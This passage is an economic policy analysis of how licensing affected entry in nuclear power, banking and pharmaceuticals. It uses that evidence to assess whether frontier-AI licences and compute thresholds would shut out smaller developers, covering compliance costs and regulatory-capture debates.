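Most of the other companies stopped because the projects no longer made financial sense. Davis and Wolfram cite figures showing that construction accounts for almost 80% of the total cost of nuclear power, compared with only 15% for a natural gas plant. Nuclear Engineering International named the capital cost of new plants as the main obstacle to a revival. Gas then became cheap, which lowered the price reactor owners could get for their electricity. The Manhattan Institute's *Is There a Future for Nuclear Power in the United States?* adds that low gas prices and changes in electricity markets hurt single-reactor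 plants most.

Part of the construction cost is still a cost of getting the licence, because safety rules affect how thick a reactor's walls must be, how many backup systems it needs and how long it takes to build. Davis and Wolfram did not try to estimate that part. A regulator can therefore keep firms out without refusing anyone a licence, if meeting its standard makes the product too expensive to sell.

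Some newcomers are trying to enter the industry with different designs. In early 2025 the NRC was reviewing an application from TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, to build a commercial reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. The NRC had already issued construction permits for test reactors to the start-up Kairos Power and to Abilene Christian University. None of the three is a traditional utility, so licensing doesn't restrict the industry to established operators. But a construction permit doesn't allow its holder to run the reactor, and a test reactor may never lead to a commercial one.

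### Banking: a licence with a test of need

A new American bank needs a charter from a state or the federal Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. To take insured deposits, it also needs approval from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A bank licence covers the company, which can then open branches and make as many loans as its capital and the rules allow.

Congress made it harder to open a bank in 1935, after thousands of banks had failed in the Depression. *Entry into U.S. Banking Markets* quotes the economist Sam Peltzman, who described the aim as preventing another such collapse. Officials had to consider an applicant's capital, management and prospects, and whether the community needed another bank. They could therefore reject a sound applicant because its town already had enough banks. Chartering thus worked somewhat like a quota, although nobody set a national limit.

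Peltzman (1965), in *Entry in commercial banking*, compared the formation of new banks before and after the restrictions on entry, taking account of how profitable banking was. He concluded that the restrictions roughly halved the number of new banks between 1936 and 1962. This is one of the clearest findings that a licence reduced entry into an industry, but it compares two very different periods. Congress introduced deposit insurance and limits on interest rates at about the same time, and either could have made starting a bank more or less attractive.

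Banking still had many firms despite slower entry, with between about 13,000 and 14,500 commercial banks from the 1940s to the mid-1980s. Some regulators also enforced the test of need more strictly than others. James Saxon, who became Comptroller of the Currency in 1961, approved applications much more freely than his predecessors, and the number of new national banks jumped within a few years.

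### Why 14,500 banks became 4,000

The number of banks began its long fall in the mid-1980s. The following figures are rounded from the FDIC's records.

| Year | Commercial banks |
|---|---|
| 1984 | 14,500 |
| 1990 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 8,300 |
| 2010 | 6,500 |
| 2020 | 4,400 |
| 2023 | 4,000 |

The number of banks fell before 2010 mainly because governments removed a rule that had kept it artificially high. For much of the twentieth century, many states limited a bank to a single office or a single county, so a large state needed hundreds of separate banks. A history from the Cato Institute reports that inefficient banks probably supported these limits because they kept competitors away. States relaxed the limits from the 1970s onwards, and the Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 removed most of the remaining barriers between states. Banks could then expand by buying others and turning them into branches.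 Most of the banks that disappeared had merged, though many failed in the 1980s and early 1990s.

A licence can increase the number of firms if it limits how much each holder may do. An AI licence that allowed each company only one large training run a year might lead investors who wanted three runs to set up three companies.

Mergers continued after 2010, but hardly any new banks opened to replace those that disappeared. If new banks had kept opening at their earlier average of about 130 a year, about 1,600 more would have opened between the end of 2010 and the end of 2023. If all of them had survived, they would have offset nearly two thirds of the fall in the number of banks in those years.

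### How much regulation deterred new banks

Only four new banks opened between 2010 and 2015. Many bankers and politicians blamed the rules that followed the financial crisis, including the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014) tested that explanation using the date and county of new bank openings from 1976 to 2013. Its model predicts entry from interest rates, population, income and the main changes in banking law.

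The model predicts that the weak economy and low interest rates of 2013 alone, without any of the changes that followed the crisis, would have cut the number of new banks from 136 in 2006 to 34 a year, a fall of 75%. It predicts only nine new banks, a fall of 94%, with the healthy economy of 2006 but all the changes that began around 2010.

The two percentages add up to more than 100 because the effects multiply. If the economy deters three quarters of potential founders and something else deters 94% of the rest, about two new banks open a year, which is close to the actual number.

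The 94% does not isolate the effect of regulation, because the model uses a single variable, which switches on in 2010, to measure everything that changed around then, including the new rules, interest rates close to zero and investors' greater fear of risk. Adams and Gramlich conclude that regulation by itself could have caused anything from none of the fall to more than nine tenths of it.

Some later accounts have presented the paper's minimum estimate as a maximum. The Richmond Fed (2015) wrote that low interest rates and weak demand explained as much as 80% of the fall, whereas the revised paper's estimate is at least 75%. James Chessin, chief economist of the American Bankers Association, accepted that low rates mattered but told InsideSources that they were "not the only reason" for the lack of new banks, which is consistent with the paper.

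Some of their other evidence suggests that regulation was not the cause. Existing banks also expanded into new areas much less in those years, even though some of the new requirements applied only to new banks. Banks' running costs, which should have included most of the cost of complying with the rules, did not rise as a share of their assets. But neither fact rules out an effect from stricter rules on mortgages and capital, which applied to every bank.

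The application fee is small compared with the capital a founder has to raise. The median filing fee across the states is $3,000, which is 0.2% of the median capital requirement of $1.5 million. Capital requirements vary from $3 million in Georgia to more than $30 million for a bank in New York City. In 2009, the FDIC also lengthened the period in which a new bank must keep to its approved business plan from three years to seven, which some observers thought had made starting a bank less attractive.

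### What happened when interest rates rose

*Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that an average of 185 new banks opened each year from 1960 to 2006, but fewer than seven a year from 2010 to 2024. Nine opened in 2023, when interest rates rose above 5%, which suggests that low rates had not been the main obstacle.

Jones and colleagues credit most of the recent decline to technology. Online banking lets an existing bank serve customers in a distant town without opening an office there, so there is less room for a new local bank. In their model, which uses national figures for 1960 to 2023, a typical increase in business spending on information technology lowers the number of new banks from 182 a year to 94. (Here "typical" means one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a quantity varies.)

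Regulation matters more in their results than this ranking suggests, because they measure it in two parts. A typical increase in pages of federal regulations lowers the figure by 34 banks, and a typical increase in the capital that new banks start with lowers it by 57. Compounded, the two effects lower it by about 80, close to the 88 for technology.

All these measures are crude. The page count covers rules for the whole economy, not only for banks. Spending on technology rose almost continuously over the period, so it may reflect other long trends, such as the growing advantage of large banks. The model also predicts 16 new banks in 2023, nearly twice the actual number.

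Jones and colleagues estimate that a typical reduction in both the page count and the starting capital today would bring about 13 more new banks a year according to their detailed results, or five to six according to their conclusion. Both figures are far below the earlier average, so a standard that once helped keep firms out may matter much less after the industry has changed.

Their model covers only traditional banks, and other companies seem to be getting more interested in bank charters. In 2025 the Comptroller's office received 14 applications for new charters, nearly as many as in the previous four years combined. That December it conditionally approved five trust banks for companies that deal in digital assets, three of which already had state charters. These trust banks generally don't take insured deposits, so they do little to replace the local banks that disappeared. But the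 increase in applications suggests that the number of applicants depends partly on whether companies expect the regulator to welcome them, even when the law stays the same.

### Pharmaceuticals: a licence for each product

American drug law licenses the product rather than the company. Since 1938 a company has had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe. At first it could start selling the drug after a waiting period unless the FDA objected. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in other countries, Congress required companies to prove that a drug works and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval. Any drug that meets the standard can get approval, and the FDA does not limit how many it approves.

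The number of new drugs fell sharply after the law changed in 1962. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Peltzman reported that companies introduced about 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 and about 16 a year in the rest of the 1960s. He predicted how many they would have introduced under the old law, using the relation between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs before 1962. The prediction was close to the old average, so he attributed practically the whole fall to the new requirements. He also found little sign that the requirements had kept many useless drugs off the market, and estimated that their net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on medicines.

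Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and that companies may have already made the easier discoveries in the 1940s and 1950s. Peltzman's method can't separate a shortage of easy discoveries from the effect of the law, because both would make new drugs rarer than expected for the market's size.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tried to separate the effect of regulation from that of scientific difficulty in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). They compared the United States with Britain, where drug companies faced the same scientific difficulties but looser rules. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs for a given amount of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened anyway, this suggests that American regulation accounts for the remaining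 factor of two, a large effect but well short of the whole decline. British companies also sold drugs in the United States, so American rules may have affected them too, in which case the comparison understates the effect.

### What happened to small drug companies

The number of companies introducing new drugs fell along with the number of new drugs. In *Structural Effects of Regulation on Innovation in the Ethical Drug Industry* (1976), Grabowski and Vernon counted about 50 such companies in 1957–61, about 35 in 1962–66 and fewer than 25 in 1967–71. These figures don't show how many companies left the industry, since a company that introduced no new drugs could still sell its older ones.

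In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), Lacy Glenn Thomas, one of the three economists behind the British comparison, again used British companies as a comparison group. He found that regulation had severely reduced the research productivity of smaller American companies. The largest companies lost much less, and they gained sales because they faced fewer competing new drugs. The same standard applied to every company, but it affected which companies remained in the market as well as how many.

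Few companies have ever won approval for a new drug. In *Lessons from 60 years of pharmaceutical innovation* (2009), Bernard Munos counted 1,222 new drugs approved since 1950. Only 261 of the roughly 4,300 companies engaged in drug research, or 6%, had ever registered one. Of those 261, 105 still existed in 2009, and most of the others had disappeared in mergers.

Those figures also show that thousands of companies work on new drugs without ever getting a licence to sell one. They can do this because most of the spending comes late. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen estimated in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (2016) that a company spends about $1.4 billion for each approved drug, including failures but not the cost of capital. About two thirds of that goes on trials in people. A small company can often raise enough for laboratory work and an early trial, then sell the drug or itself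 to a large company that pays for the rest.

In 1978, scientists at Genentech, a two-year-old start-up, and their partners produced human insulin in bacteria. Genentech licensed the method to Eli Lilly, an established insulin maker, which obtained FDA approval in 1982 for the resulting insulin, the first genetically engineered drug. A count of approvals includes Lilly but not Genentech, although Genentech had the new capability first.

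AI could develop the same way under a law that requires permission only to release a model, as the MONITOR Act would. A small developer could train a model and sell it to a company that already knows how to satisfy the regulator. The number of companies with approved models might then stay low while the number able to build models grew. Requiring a licence for each training run would prevent this, since the small developer would need permission before it had anything to sell.

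### The three industries compared

The table compares the evidence for the three industries. "Share credited to licensing" means the share of the change shown in the row above.

| | Nuclear power | Banking | Pharmaceuticals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of licence | Standard | Standard, with a test of need after 1935 | Standard |
| What needs a licence | Each reactor | Each company | Each drug |
| Cost of compliance | Unknown share of construction, which is almost 80% of total cost | Filing fee about 0.2% of required capital, other costs unclear | Up to two thirds of development spending, though companies would run some trials anyway |
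| Change in numbers | From over 25 equal-sized operators to under 15 by 2009 | From over 130 new banks a year to fewer than seven after 2009 | From about 42 new drugs a year to about 16 in the 1960s |
| Share credited to licensing | Little or none | Anywhere from none to over nine tenths | From about a factor of two to nearly all |

The drug studies provide the best evidence that a standard licence can reduce entry. Pharmaceuticals is also the industry where meeting the standard takes up the largest known share of total cost. A licence for frontier AI would probably need to be similarly expensive relative to training to have a similar effect. SB 53's requirements cost far less than that, since they consist mainly of documents.

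The United States has 21 nuclear operators and about 4,000 commercial banks. Both industries require a licence, and neither has a fixed quota. A reactor costs billions of dollars, whereas a bank in many states can open with a few million. Demand also explains part of the gap, since many towns can support a bank but few need a reactor. Still, the comparison suggests that entry costs have affected the number of firms more than the licence requirement has.

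### What AI has in common with them

Frontier AI currently looks most like nuclear power. Only a few companies can afford the hardware, the sites are large and easy to find, and a licence for a training run or data centre would come before the dangerous activity begins, as a reactor licence does. AI also resembles pharmaceuticals, because a small company can sell its work to a larger one before it has to pay the full cost of approval. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have already absorbed much of three AI start-ups this way, without any licensing law.

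Researchers would also have the same difficulty measuring the effect of an AI licence that Adams and Gramlich had with banks. Governments are most likely to introduce licensing after a serious accident, when investors might also lose confidence. If the number of new developers then fell, it would be hard to show that the licence was the cause. Comparing a country that introduced licensing with a similar one that did not would provide better evidence, as the comparison with Britain did for drugs.

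### Where the comparison fails

The most important difference is that the cost of building a given AI capability falls quickly, while a nuclear plant of a given size has remained extremely expensive for decades. If a $10 billion reactor became three times cheaper every year, as the compute needed for a given AI capability may do, the reactor would cost $370 million after three years and $41 million after five. The NRC might then face thousands of applicants, and inspectors would have to look for undeclared reactors.

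A licence for AI systems of a fixed capability could therefore begin in conditions like those of nuclear power and end in conditions like those of banking. Officials halved the number of new banks, if Peltzman is right, but still had more than 13,000 banks to supervise.

AI models are also harder to control through licensing because they can be copied. Anyone who has a model's weights can duplicate them at almost no cost, while nobody can duplicate a finished reactor or bank. A rival chemist can often work out how to make a known drug for a small fraction of what it cost to develop, but drug licensing still works because the copier needs a factory and a way to reach patients, and pharmacies won't stock an unapproved product. A copied AI model needs only enough hardware to run it, so a licence can't control who has the capability once the weights are public or stolen.

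Drug companies, banks and power companies also have a strong reason to apply for a licence, because it gives them access to paying customers. An unlicensed bank can't offer insured deposits, and a company gets little value from a drug it isn't licensed to sell. But an AI developer can use a model privately, for example to write software, trade on financial markets or build its next model. A licence that worked by controlling access to customers wouldn't restrain a developer that did this.

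## Whether thresholds and licences shut out only smaller developers

Drug regulation reduced the research productivity of small American companies much more than that of large ones, and critics of AI licensing expect licensing to have a similar effect on AI developers. They argue that complying with a rule costs the same whatever the developer's size, so it takes up more of a small developer's budget and gives established companies an advantage over newcomers. In their view, the rule ends up removing newcomers while the largest developers, who create most of the risk, carry on.

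If compliance cost $5 million, it would add less than 4% to the cost of a $139 million training run, the earlier estimate for 10^26 FLOP, but it would double the cost of a $5 million run. The first two steps of the argument are therefore sound, at least where compliance costs are fixed. The third depends on whether the rule covers the small developer.

How much shutting out small developers reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on how much of that risk comes from them. Suppose five large developers each carry a 4% risk of catastrophe and seven small ones each carry a 0.5% risk. The combined risk is 21.3%, and removing all seven small developers lowers it only to 18.5%. If all twelve carry a 2% risk each, removing the same seven lowers the combined risk from 21.5% to 9.6%.

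### The critics' case against licensing

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argue that a licence would harm competition and fail to contain dangerous models, and would "at most, buy a few years of time." They reason that malicious developers can ignore it, and that enforcement would require ever more intrusive surveillance of data centres as training became cheaper. Their example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, which took 60 days to train on 384 Nvidia A100 chips, at a cost they put at under $1 million.

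Thresholds and licences would harm competition if they left only a handful of companies able to build the best models. Thousands of applications might then share one model's security flaws, and one model's bias could lead every employer to reject the same job applicant. Those few companies would also gain power over public opinion and policy.

A licence that keeps nobody out can't concentrate the market, but both criticisms could be true if law-abiding developers stay out and others don't. They could also both be true if a licence works for its first few years, while training is expensive, and fails later. In either case, the licence would exclude some of the developers most likely to follow safety rules.

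In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) compare four kinds of AI regulation and expect licensing to harm competition more than disclosure or registration would. Smaller developers may be unable to afford licensing, and very demanding requirements could amount to a partial ban. They also consider licensing especially prone to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators. They cite research linking lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state licenses healthcare occupations.

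Their evidence on entry comes from medicines, medical devices and licensed occupations, so it supports a warning about AI more than a forecast. It is also mixed, since some studies found licensing improved healthcare quality. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of their work, favours incident reporting and outside audits with government oversight. Audits also have a fixed cost, so this alternative might lower the barrier to entry without removing it.

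Defenders of open-weight models also argue that openness helps safety. Beren (2024), in *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation*, credits the open-source community with most recent progress in AI safety. He wants regulation to favour newcomers because spreading power over AI more widely seems safer to him, though he still supports independent audits of the leading laboratories. If he is right, excluding newcomers could slow safety research and so raise the risk from each remaining developer. But the benefit of admitting newcomers has to be weighed against the extra attempts they make and the fact that developers can't recall published weights.

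### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

The leading companies' lobbying is part of the case for regulatory capture. OpenAI has changed its requests several times since Sam Altman called for a licensing agency in 2023. According to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025), the top companies had moved by March 2025 from "begging for regulation" to promoting policies that would help them grow and beat China. That August, OpenAI warned California's governor that a patchwork of state laws could slow innovation without improving safety.

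In 2026 OpenAI began to support some state laws as a route to a national one. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, calls this "reverse federalism." Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) describes it as lobbying states for safety laws "that the industry can live with." Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (9 September 2026) called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, the rules would also apply to OpenAI's competitors and include independent assessment and evaluation before release.

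Anthropic has also preferred federal rules to differing state ones. But it supported California's SB 53 in a 2025 letter, reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, partly because the bill would "formalize practices" that it and other leading developers already followed. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the leading companies slow down together and give outside evaluators desks in their offices. He also asked Congress to require transparency and third-party audits, and suggested that, because of antitrust law, the government mediate talks between companies.

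David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. Insisting on their preferred regulations first, he said, would show "another bid for regulatory capture." Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that audits are a fixed cost that start-ups can't absorb, while legal liability grows with the harm a product does. In his essay, Amodei asked for audits but didn't mention product liability. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks big business created the rules, so the companies have no need to capture them.

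On the public-interested reading, the companies want rules because each would lose ground by being careful alone. Anthropic argued in its letter that, without SB 53, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety work to compete. Some safety advocates have welcomed OpenAI's change of position. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Politico he was pleasantly surprised that the company endorsed the Illinois law, which requires outside audits. OpenAI has also published a plan for mandatory federal evaluation of the most capable models. Zvi wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that the plan exceeded expectations, though it didn't convey the full scope of the problem.

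Much of this evidence is consistent with either a safety motive or a profit motive. Under both, a law that requires what Anthropic already does would add almost nothing to Anthropic's costs but would raise those of a less careful rival. A bill's contents are more informative than its supporters' motives. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by amuse, says that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act. The act's revenue and spending minimums reserve the heaviest duties for the very largest developers, and a company trying to burden start-ups would have little reason to want them. The case for regulatory capture would be stronger if an incumbent lobbied to lower those minimums, or to replace its legal liability with a certificate of compliance.

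OpenAI's call for capability-based rules is harder to judge. Such rules could cover a small developer with an efficient and dangerous model, which is what a regulator worried about catastrophe should want. But without an exemption for small developers, they could also impose the full fixed cost of compliance on a company with little money.

The government's conduct in 2026 suggests that the incumbents had not already captured it. The Commerce Department's June order took two of Anthropic's model families offline, and in July *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. However, large companies reportedly saw the government's confidential review framework before open-source developers had much chance to, so they may have had better access to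 officials without controlling them.

### Estimates of compliance costs

There is little evidence on how large the fixed cost is. The European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act put compliance at €29,277 a year for an AI product that costs €170,000 to develop, or about 17% of the development cost. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023), which cites this figure, calls it too low. The figure is also for a product thousands of times cheaper than a frontier model, and the AI Act's duties for the most powerful models differ from those for ordinary products.

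*Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* also compares two hypothetical companies, one with ten times the revenue of the other. Each pays the same fixed compliance cost plus 5% of its revenue. When the fixed cost triples, the smaller company's total cost rises from 15% of revenue to 35%, while the larger company's rises from 6% to 8%. The inputs are assumptions, so the example illustrates the objection but doesn't show what any real company pays. Companies don't have to report compliance costs separately unless the costs are large enough to matter to investors.

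The committee's analysis of SB 53 gives no estimate of what compliance would cost a developer. It cites three trade groups that complained of "significant costs" but gave no figure. The law mainly requires developers to write, follow and publish documents, and Anthropic said it was already doing most of this. The extra cost for a leading developer is therefore probably small, while a newcomer would have to set up its risk assessments and reporting from scratch.

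Even the illustrative $5 million is small compared with the cost of a frontier model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for a training programme in 2026 and $1 billion to $3 billion per model in late 2027. Compliance would add 0.2% to 0.5% to the 2027 figures. A more demanding rule could cost much more. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) discusses requiring developers to argue, with evidence, that a system is safe. It accepts that this would be more expensive, but expects the cost to fall on a few developers with enough resources to absorb it.

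### Market concentration after Europe's data protection law

The best measurement of a comparable effect comes from a study of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside companies supplied more than 27,000 websites with services such as advertising, hosting and audience measurement. A week after enforcement began, the websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained the most.

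A 17% rise is noticeable but not enormous. On the usual index of concentration, where a market of n equal-sized companies scores 1/n, it is like going from twelve equal companies to just over ten.

Overall concentration returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018. The working paper behind the study (2022) reports that advertising was an exception, with concentration 25% higher after a week and still 6% higher at the end of the year. Regulators had paid the most attention to advertising, which suggests that the effect might have lasted longer elsewhere under stricter enforcement. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so concentration may have fallen back because small suppliers had learned to comply or because websites had stopped worrying about enforcement. The number of suppliers per website had also been growing for years, and the study had no clean comparison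 group to separate that trend from a fading of the initial effect.

The finding applies only partly to AI. The GDPR had no size threshold that exempted small suppliers, whereas SB 53 exempts every developer below 10^26 FLOP. The effect also came through customers, because websites faced fines of up to 4% of global revenue for mishandling personal data and could reduce their legal risk by dropping a little-known supplier. A business that buys access to an AI model has no similar duty under SB 53, so it has less reason to avoid a small developer. A law that penalised businesses for using unlicensed models would be much closer to the GDPR, and could push customers towards the best-known developers even if many others had licences.

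### Who pays when the threshold is high

Supporters of thresholds reply that a high threshold exempts small developers. The next table compares the $5 million compliance cost with the cost of training runs of different sizes, first at $2 per chip-hour and then after three years of hardware improving 1.35-fold a year.

| Training run | Chip cost now | Compliance as a share | Share after three years | Threshold reached |
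|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP | $5 million | 100% | 246% | Neither |
| 10^25 FLOP | $13.9 million | 36% | 88% | European |
| 10^26 FLOP | $139 million | 3.6% | 9% | European and American |
| 10^27 FLOP | $1.4 billion | 0.4% | 0.9% | European and American |

The developer whose costs would double is far below both thresholds, so it pays nothing. The reply is convincing for now at the American threshold, but less so at the European one, where $5 million would be more than a third of the chip cost of the smallest covered run. Shares of chip cost somewhat overstate the burden, since developers also pay for staff and experiments.

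A fixed threshold can also exempt start-ups at first but become a barrier to them later. As hardware gets cheaper, smaller companies cross the threshold and have to pay the same compliance costs from smaller budgets.

A cost of 3.6% is unlikely to keep many developers out. In the earlier example of a market with room for twelve developers, a compliance cost of $5 million a year would lower that number by only half a percent. Compliance would have to cost about $91 million a year to reduce the number from twelve to eleven.

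Waiting for permission could cost a newcomer much more than the paperwork. Suppose a start-up spends $50 million a month and has nothing to sell until a regulator approves its first model. A three-month review would cost it $150 million, thirty times the illustrative compliance cost of $5 million. An incumbent would lose some sales of its new model during the review but could keep selling its old ones. Delay is a better argument against licences than against reporting thresholds, which let a company proceed without waiting.

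A shortage of approved assessors could lengthen the wait. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, review the assessor market's capacity and barriers to entry every year. The review would reveal a shortage but wouldn't end it on its own.

Exempting small developers spares them the cost of oversight, but it also reduces safety because it leaves them without that oversight. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 objected that it left out small developers with powerful models, and gave DeepSeek as an example. Governor Newsom had similarly warned when he vetoed SB 1047 that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security."

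### Stopping short of a threshold or leaving a market

Developers can also respond to a threshold by avoiding it. A company that planned a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could stop just below 10^26 and save about $28 million in computing as well as the $5 million for compliance. Under the scaling law that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson used, the part of the model's loss that training can remove would be only 3% higher. If the company had planned 10^27 FLOP, stopping at the same point would make that part of the loss 43% higher, a large sacrifice for a small saving on compliance. Avoidance therefore makes sense mainly for developers whose planned runs are just above the threshold, and hardly at all for the leaders.

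Guha and colleagues point out that companies may alter products to avoid export controls. Nvidia, for example, designed its H800 chip to fall within the American limits on sales to China. AI developers could probably stay under compute thresholds in a similar way, because changing the size of a training run is easier than redesigning a chip.

Public compute estimates can't show whether any developer has limited a training run to avoid a threshold. Economists usually look for an unusual number of companies just below a threshold, but Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are too imprecise for that. An error of their average size could make a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP look like one of 2 × 10^26. A low figure can also have other causes. DeepSeek stayed well below the European threshold with V3, but it trained the model before the duties for general-purpose models began, and a limited supply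 of chips would explain the figure just as well. Better evidence would be internal documents, or repeated reports to an auditor of runs slightly below the threshold.

A developer could also withhold its models from a strict jurisdiction. In the GDPR study, websites with a small share of European users cut more suppliers than websites with a large share, perhaps because the maximum fine depended on worldwide revenue. An AI developer with few European customers might likewise decide that selling there is not worth the legal risk.

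Neither response reduces the number of capable developers much. A company that stops training at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP gets almost the same model as it would have otherwise, and one that withdraws from Europe still has its model. A ceiling on training compute gives developers a stronger reason to move training abroad, because staying means giving up the larger run.

### What each side has to show

People who want few frontier developers see excluding newcomers as the purpose of a licence, but those who want competition see it as the harm.

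Thresholds and licences reduce risk by limiting the number of developers only if they exclude companies that would otherwise have built dangerous systems. Excluding companies that could never have afforded to build one achieves nothing, and *Certified Safe* (2024) notes that training costs were already prohibitive for most firms. The remaining developers must also not become much more dangerous once they have fewer rivals and outside critics. If licensing cuts the number of developers from twelve to five, and each of the twelve carried a 2% risk, the total risk falls only if each of the five stays below about 4.7%.

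Anyone who opposes a rule because it limits competition has to show that it is expensive or slow enough to keep capable newcomers out. That is doubtful for SB 53 and more plausible for a licence with long reviews. If the argument is that competition makes AI safer, the effect has to be large. Twelve developers would be as safe as five with a 2% risk each only if the risk from each fell to about 0.84%, less than half. Someone who doubts that competition could reduce risk that much can still argue that its economic benefits are worth 12 percentage points of additional risk, but has to defend that trade openly.
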